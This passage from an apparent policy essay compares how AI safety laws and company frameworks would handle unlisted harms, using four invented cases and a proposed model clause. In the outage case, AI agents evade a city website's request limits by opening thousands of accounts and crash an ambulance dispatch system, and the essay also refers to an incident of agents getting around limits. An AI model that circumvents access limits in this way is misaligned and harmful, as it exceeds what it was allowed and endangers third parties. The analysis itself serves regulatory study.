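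Legislators can reduce this uncertainty by saying what kind of similarity they want. California's vetoed SB 1047 partly did this by covering other grave harms "of comparable severity", which refers to the harm's size rather than its cause. A law could go further by covering any harm above a stated threshold and stating that its list only gives examples. *Ejusdem generis* is a presumption about what legislators meant, so clear wording can usually overcome it.

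The wording of a company's own framework may matter in the same way. California can penalize a large developer for not following its own framework, so a court may have to decide what a company meant by "other severe risks". A company that wants its promise to cover unfamiliar hazards should say so, because a court is more likely to read a vague phrase narrowly when it follows a short list of weapons.

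### Over-compliance by banks

Open-ended clauses can also do harm without any court case, because a business that can't tell where its duties end may refuse lawful customers to stay out of trouble. Banks have faced this choice under the Bank Secrecy Act and related rules, which require them to watch for money laundering and report suspicious activity.

*Banking at the Border, Money Laundering, and “Derisking”* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how some banks near the US border with Mexico "derisk" by denying or restricting services to legitimate customers because they fear breaking the rules. In GAO's survey, an estimated 80% of banks in the region (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had closed accounts for reasons connected with money-laundering risk. Small businesses that handle a lot of cash were among the business customers that banks most often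 reported dropping.

That 80% is the share of banks that closed any accounts for this reason, not the share of customers who lost them. Some of those customers may have been laundering money, and the region is higher-risk. GAO found that in 2016 its branches filed, on average, two and a half times as many suspicious-activity reports as branches in other high-risk counties.

Another result is better evidence of over-compliance. An estimated 80% of the banks, with the same margin of error, limited or did not offer accounts to customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew heightened oversight. GAO says only that this "could indicate" derisking. That caution is fair, since a bank might have had other good reasons to refuse the same people.

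Radical Compliance's *Report Flags ‘Derisking Risk’ in Banking Sector* (2018) quotes a GAO passage in which bankers described some types of customer as very risky for the bank "with very little reward". Several said that recent enforcement had made them more conservative. The article adds that derisking can push criminals out of the banking system, making them harder for investigators to find.

A bank can close a customer's account without any prejudice against the customer. In an invented example, an account earns the bank $500 a year and costs $400 to monitor. It also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $2 million penalty, which adds an expected cost of $200. Keeping the account would lose the bank an average of $100 a year, so the bank closes it. If clearer guidance cut the chance of a penalty to 1 in 40,000 for a bank that did the required checks, the expected penalty would fall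 to $50 and the bank would keep the customer.

In this example, monitoring uses up most of the profit before the bank considers any penalty. Even a clear rule that required expensive checks could therefore lead the bank to close the same customers' accounts. GAO's figures don't separate the effects of unclear duties from those of costly ones, so they support a warning about catch-alls but don't show how much of the harm comes from vagueness.

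Exporters have similar incentives, but neither the license statistics nor companies' 2004 complaints show how much lawful trade exporters refuse. The complaints are good evidence only that exporters worried about the knowledge test.

An AI developer may be even quicker than a bank to refuse a customer, because one user often brings in only a few dollars a month. But clearer wording would not always help. The order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was clear about who needed a license, and lawful users lost access only because the company couldn't sort its customers by nationality.

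### A simple test of whether a catch-all pays

These costs can be set against the harm that a clause prevents. As an illustration, a catch-all is worth having if

*q* × *d* × *H* > *N* × *a*

where *q* is the chance each year of a severe unlisted use, *d* the chance that the clause stops it, *H* the harm it would cause, *N* the number of lawful transactions that the clause burdens each year, and *a* the average cost of each burden.

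Suppose *q* is 2%, *d* is 25% and *H* is $1 billion. The clause then prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. If it burdens 10,000 lawful transactions at $300 each, it costs $3 million, so it passes. If its chance of stopping the harmful use is only 10%, it prevents $2 million of expected harm and fails, since it needs a 15% chance to break even.

The table also includes two other designs. One is a stricter version that stops slightly more harm but burdens three times as many customers. The other places no burden on customers but requires a written review before each of 20 releases a year, at $50,000 per review.

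| Design | Chance of stopping the harm | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | 25% | $5 million | $3 million | Passes |
| Original clause, less effective | 10% | $2 million | $3 million | Fails |
| Stricter clause | 30% | $6 million | $9 million | Fails |
| Review before release | 10% | $2 million | $1 million | Passes |

All these numbers are invented. The stricter clause prevents $1 million more harm than the original but costs $6 million more, so it isn't enough to ask whether a catch-all is worthwhile as a whole. The review passes even though it is fairly ineffective, because it burdens so few people.

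The least reliable estimate is *q*. The original clause breaks even when *q* is 1.2%, and there is no good basis for choosing 2% over 1% for a use that no one has described. The choice of *H* matters just as much. Adding a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, which the clause would also stop a quarter of the time, would add $25 million to its expected benefit. A few extreme possibilities, which experts know least about, can therefore decide the result.

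The test also leaves out who benefits and who bears the burden. The fraud's investors would benefit from a clause that stopped it, while the burden might fall on students, small firms and security researchers who had nothing to do with them. An average of $300 can combine a minor delay for most customers with the loss of a contract for a few. If officials are inconsistent, they may also treat two identical businesses differently, and the total does not include that unfairness.

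Some customers will switch to another model. If the fraudster moves to a less careful developer, blocking his account prevents little harm, and *d* should be lower than an estimate based on the developer's own records. But the investigation may also uncover a new danger that the developer can add to its list and test for in later models. The formula omits this benefit because it includes only the harm that the clause prevents in a single year.

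## The same unlisted uses under each kind of clause

The chance that a clause stops a harmful use depends heavily on the use. Four invented cases give some idea of how much it varies:

- **The fraud.** A customer runs the $2 billion investment fraud with a model's help and reads the results every morning.
- **The outage.** An insurance company asks 400 AI agents to collect ambulance response times from a city website. The site limits how often each visitor can ask, so the agents open thousands of accounts. The flood of requests also knocks out the dispatch system, which shares a server with the site, for nine hours. Two patients die waiting for ambulances.
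- **The dissidents.** A foreign interior ministry uses a model to work out who wrote anonymous posts criticizing the government, and who the writers' friends are.
- **The glue.** A university laboratory uses a model to develop a better glue for shoes. The work is lawful, and no expert considers the field dangerous. A year later, a chemist realizes that the method removes an obstacle to making a chemical weapon.

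OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, the EU Code and California's SB 53 can be applied to these cases as written. The other two clauses need some assumed terms. Under the terms assumed here, an export-style clause requires a license to serve a foreign customer if the developer knows, or the government has told it, that the customer intends to use the model for weapons of mass destruction, for military purposes in an embargoed country, or for repression. A general duty on the British pattern requires developers to protect everyone from death and injury that their models may cause, so far as is reasonably practicable.

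| | Fraud | Outage | Dissidents | Glue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Account closed under the usage policy | Incident response, but no new tests required | Account may be closed | New tests after someone recognizes the danger, if the company chooses |
| EU Code | Report in 15 days, and possibly new safeguards | Report in 2 to 10 days | Report in 15 days if EU rights law applies | New assessment within "a reasonable amount of time" of recognition |
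| SB 53 | Nothing, if the customer's oversight is meaningful | Report in 15 days, if this was a loss of control | Nothing | Framework review, up to a year after recognition |
| Export-style clause | Nothing | Nothing | License needed once the developer knows | Nothing until an official notice, or until a customer's plans become known |
| General duty | Nothing | Precautions before release | Unclear | Precautions once the developer learns of the danger |

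### The fraud

The developer's investigators are most likely to notice the fraud, perhaps after a classifier flags the account or a bank complains. Their evidence would be the conversations, in which the customer asks for records of trades that never happened. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for far larger harms, though it says its other safety measures address many smaller ones. The investigators would probably close the account, and neither company's framework would require anything more.

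In Europe the developer would have to look beyond its own logs. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) tells signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of a serious incident. A newspaper story about the ruined investors could therefore start the process if somebody connects the fraud with the model. The 15 days begin when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, and it must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the losses. If the fraud undermines the developer's argument that the model's risks are acceptable, the developer must also reassess those risks and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model.

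The result in California depends on whether the customer's oversight was "meaningful", a word that *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) does not define. Suppose the model sends investors 3,000 emails a day and the customer reads 20 of them. A court might well decide that nobody was meaningfully supervising the other 2,980, and the developer would then have had to report the theft. The developer's logs would record which emails the customer opened, but not how carefully he read them.

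The export-style clause does not name theft as a forbidden use, and a general duty to prevent death and injury does not cover lost savings.

### The outage

The city's dispatchers notice the outage within minutes, but they can see only traffic from thousands of accounts. Only the developer or the insurance company can link those accounts to the agents, so much depends on how soon the city contacts them.

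OpenAI's incident response plan would probably cover the outage once somebody reported it. The company's required testing would not change, because two deaths are far below its thresholds. The monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident would not help, because it applies to the company's own evaluations and training rather than to a customer's agents.

The EU Code (Samwald et al.) sets its shortest reporting deadline, two days, for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The dispatch system was working again after nine hours, so the developer could argue that the disruption was reversible. The developer would then have five days if the flood of requests counts as a cyberattack, and otherwise ten because of the deaths. The Code covers this case better before release, since its examples include risks to critical infrastructure and its sources of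 risk include poor coordination between AI systems. A careful signatory might therefore have tested for something similar.

California's law covers more of this case than its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries suggests. A developer must also report a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", and one injury is enough. It is debatable whether anyone lost control of these agents, since they were still doing the task the insurance company gave them. If nobody had been hurt, this provision would not have applied. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm, which excludes many near misses.

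The export-style clause fails completely. The insurance company wanted statistics, so there was no forbidden purpose for the developer to know about.

The general duty works best because it applies before anyone dies. After the Hugging Face incident, a developer can hardly claim not to know that agents get around limits, and capping the number of accounts an agent can open takes little effort. A regulator could enforce the duty by citing earlier incidents and the missing cap. The TCP case suggests that a company can be responsible for the part of a danger it controls. The developer controls its agents' default limits, so it could be responsible for them even if, as it might argue, the city should not have put both systems on one server.

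### The dissidents

An investigator at the developer might notice the ministry's requests, or a group of exiles might complain. The evidence would be ambiguous, because detectives tracing a kidnapper could ask a model the same questions. The developer would have to find out who the targets are to know what the ministry is doing.

Neither company's framework has a threshold for repression. Anthropic leaves such concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The developer could still cancel the contract, and might do so quickly if the exiles went to the press.

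Under the EU Code, whether a developer must report political surveillance as an incident can depend on where the dissidents live. The examples that signatories must consider include privacy and freedom of expression, so a developer should think about such surveillance before release. The duty to report is narrower and covers breaches of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The ministry's surveillance of a dissident in Paris may well breach such an obligation, but EU law may not apply when the ministry uses the same model in the same way against a dissident in its own capital.

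SB 53 does not cover the case because officials are supervising the model and its list does not include tracking people. An American agency would have a further defense because the law excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

The export-style clause is the strongest here, although it was designed to stop weapons. Repression is a named use, so the developer must get a license or stop once it understands what the ministry is doing. This assumes the clause is worded broadly enough to cover a general-purpose model. The EU's actual clause covers equipment specially designed for covert surveillance, which such a model is not. The clause would also do little against a developer's own government, because a domestic police force is not an export customer and officials are unlikely to send a notice that stops their own colleagues.

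The general duty is harder to apply. Identifying the writer of a post does not injure her, but the ministry may then arrest and beat her. If the developer knew this had happened to others, a court could find that the developer had exposed her to a risk it should have recognized. The court could instead decide that the duty was never meant to make a software company liable for what a foreign police force does.

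### The glue

None of the five clauses applies to the glue research before someone recognizes the danger. Each depends on something people know or could have found out, such as a causal pathway, a foreseeable risk or a customer's plans. Even the EU Code's search can draw only on what research, testing and past incidents have revealed.

Open wording doesn't solve this problem. A framework text hosted by METR (2025) covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society, without limiting it to particular weapons, but only if the risk "could reasonably foreseeably" cause that harm. Samwald and colleagues go further and invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, but people still have to think of a risk before they can take precautions against it.

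Neither the EU AI Act's coverage of unforeseen harm nor strict liability would stop the research, because both apply only after the harm has happened.

The only way to stop the glue project in time would be to stop every project like it. If 100,000 harmless-looking projects used the model and one of them led to a weapon, the rule would have to stop the other 99,999 as well. No test could pick out the glue project, because nobody yet knows what distinguishes it from the others.

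Once the chemist recognizes the danger and tells the developer, the clauses differ a good deal in how soon they require action:

- Under the export-style clause, an official notice could restrict the model the same day. Without a notice, the developer could go on serving the laboratory indefinitely, because it knows that the laboratory wants to make glue. The clause is about the customer's intentions, and the chemist's discovery does not change them.
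- The general duty would require precautions as soon as they were reasonably practicable, though a court might take years to decide whether the developer had been quick enough.
- The EU Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report within a "reasonable amount of time" if the discovery undermines its case for release. There is no fixed deadline unless a serious incident occurs.
- Anthropic would have a chance to address the discovery in its next Risk Report, three to six months after the last one. It could move faster if it chose to. According to Anthropic, the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, three months after rewriting the whole policy.
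- SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. No incident report would be due, because nobody has been hurt.

Even then, SB 53 may not cover the glue, because it excludes publicly available information. If the laboratory had already published its method in a journal, the developer could argue that the model only repeated it. The developer's legal duty could therefore be smaller after publication, even though the danger might be greater.

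After learning of the danger, the developer would also want to know who else had asked the model about the method. Anthropic kept customers' Fable conversations for 30 days, so a year later about eleven months of them would be gone. Samwald and colleagues warn that information leading up to an incident may be lost or overwritten before a developer learns of it, but their five-year retention rule covers what the developer gathers about serious incidents, not every conversation. Keeping every conversation would make a late discovery more useful but would greatly reduce customers' privacy.

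### Making a catch-all more predictable

A legislator could make an open-ended clause easier to follow in several ways, and each has a cost.

#### A severity floor

A clause could use SB 53's severity threshold without its list of ways the harm could happen. A developer could then leave a $50,000 scam to its usage policy, but the clause would cover the $2 billion fraud whether or not the customer was watching.

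However, early warnings are often small. The outage killed two people, but the same agents might bring down a system that serves thirty cities. The floor therefore has to apply to what could happen next rather than what has already happened, which brings back some of the guesswork.

#### Official notice

A written notice is the most predictable trigger because the developer knows the date, which model is affected and what action is required, and cannot break the rule by accident.

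But an official has to learn of a danger before issuing a notice, and developers usually see it sooner. An overly broad notice can also do a lot of damage in a day, as the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic did. Notices work best for dangers the government discovers itself.

#### Investigating and reporting

A duty to investigate and report is much cheaper than a duty to stop, because most warnings are false. Suppose one warning in 20 is real and pausing a model for a ten-day investigation costs $10 million. Pausing is worthwhile only if a real danger would do more than $200 million of harm in those ten days. Few dangers would, so investigating before pausing usually makes sense, though not when the warning concerns something like a nerve agent.

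Legislators can also make developers less afraid to report incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and Samwald and colleagues specify that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The main drawback of reporting is that it relies on the developer's honesty. GovAI values Anthropic's Risk Reports but criticizes them for still depending largely on self-reporting.

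#### A safe harbor for searching

A law could protect developers from penalties for missing a hazard if they had searched for it properly and kept records. Developers would then have an incentive to search and would know how much searching was enough.

Companies might do only the minimum. A team required to spend 500 hours on open-ended testing could spend them asking a model harmless questions. The regulator would need to read some of the records, and the protection could not cover a hazard that the developer had found.

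#### Measures that expire

A regulator could order temporary safeguards against a new danger that would expire after a fixed period unless it started the process of adding the danger to the list. Developers would face an open-ended power for a few months, followed by an ordinary rule or no rule. OpenAI's Research Categories would benefit from a similar deadline.

Ninety days may be too short to understand a new hazard, and a developer might wait for the order to expire. But if regulators could renew their orders without limit, the temporary power would become permanent.

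#### Published rulings

Courts make standards clearer by publishing their decisions, and a regulator could do the same. If it explained why the outage fell under a clause and a slow website did not, the next developer could look up the answer.

California's annual incident report, due to begin in January 2027, will combine and anonymize its information, so developers may learn how many incidents the state reviewed but probably not why a borderline case counted. Final incident reports under the EU Code go to the authorities. Publishing more would reveal some companies' secrets, and in a case like the glue, a carelessly written ruling could show readers how to make the weapon.

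### A model clause

The following clause combines parts of all six ideas. In it, "the Office" means whichever regulator the legislature chooses, and "the list" means the hazards already named in the law.

> Before releasing a model, a developer must search for unlisted risks as the Office prescribes and record the results. If it has credible evidence that an unlisted use or behavior of the model could, within a year, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion, it must investigate and report to the Office within 10 days. On this or other credible evidence, the Office may order specific safeguards in writing. An order expires after 90 days unless the Office has proposed adding the risk to the list. The Office must publish its reasons, omitting dangerous details. A developer that complies is not liable under this section for a risk it missed.

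Most of the phrases address a problem that arose in one of the cases or in an existing law:

- **"As the Office prescribes"** lets the regulator set the hours, expertise and access that testers need, so that a developer cannot satisfy the law with a token search.
- **"Credible evidence"** means a specific account that somebody can check. The chemist's memo would qualify, but an anonymous post calling the model dangerous would not. This is a lower bar than knowledge in export control, because the developer only has to investigate.
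- **"Use or behavior"** covers the outage, in which the customer asked for nothing harmful.
- **"Could, within a year"** counts harm that has not happened yet, and allows a developer to add up many smaller losses from the same use.
- **"More than 50 people" and "$1 billion"** come from SB 53, so developers in three American states already work with those figures. The clause does not list any routes to harm, which leaves a court no short list of weapons to narrow it by.
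- **"This or other credible evidence"** allows the Office to act on intelligence reports or complaints without waiting for the developer. It can therefore order a pause the same day if a warning is grave enough.
- **"Specific safeguards"** requires the Office to say what it wants, much as OSHA must identify a feasible precaution.
- **"Proposed adding the risk to the list"** forces a choice between a permanent rule and no rule. A legislature would also need to set a deadline for deciding on the proposal, or the Office could leave it pending for years.
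- **"Under this section"** keeps the safe harbor small. The families of the two patients could still sue the developer for negligence.

The fraud would come under this clause as soon as the developer's investigators understood what the customer was doing, and his daily reading would make no difference. The outage would probably qualify because the same behavior could kill many more people elsewhere. For the glue, the 10 days would begin when the chemist's evidence reached the developer. The Office could act sooner, but not before the chemist recognized the danger.

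Surveillance of dissidents would mostly fall outside the clause, since it may ruin thousands of lives without killing 50 people. Adding a phrase such as "or seriously violate fundamental rights" would cover it, but would remove much of the certainty that the numbers provide. Repression is a familiar danger, so legislators can define it in the list.

The best argument against the clause is that, with enough imagination, almost any use of a capable model "could" lead to 50 deaths. A developer can be penalized for failing to report a warning but not for reporting too many, so its lawyers will tell it to report nearly everything. If twelve developers each sent 20 reports a week, the Office would receive 12,480 a year. If its 36 staff each worked 220 days a year and spent two days on each report, they could read 3,960, and the chemist's warning might be among the 8,520 left unread.

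The Office could reduce the number of reports by accepting one for each kind of use rather than one for each warning. Developers would also gradually learn from its published reasons what to leave out. But there would be no published reasons at the start, so the first years would be the worst. A legislature that won't pay for enough reviewers should probably set the severity floor higher, because unread reports cost developers money without protecting anyone.
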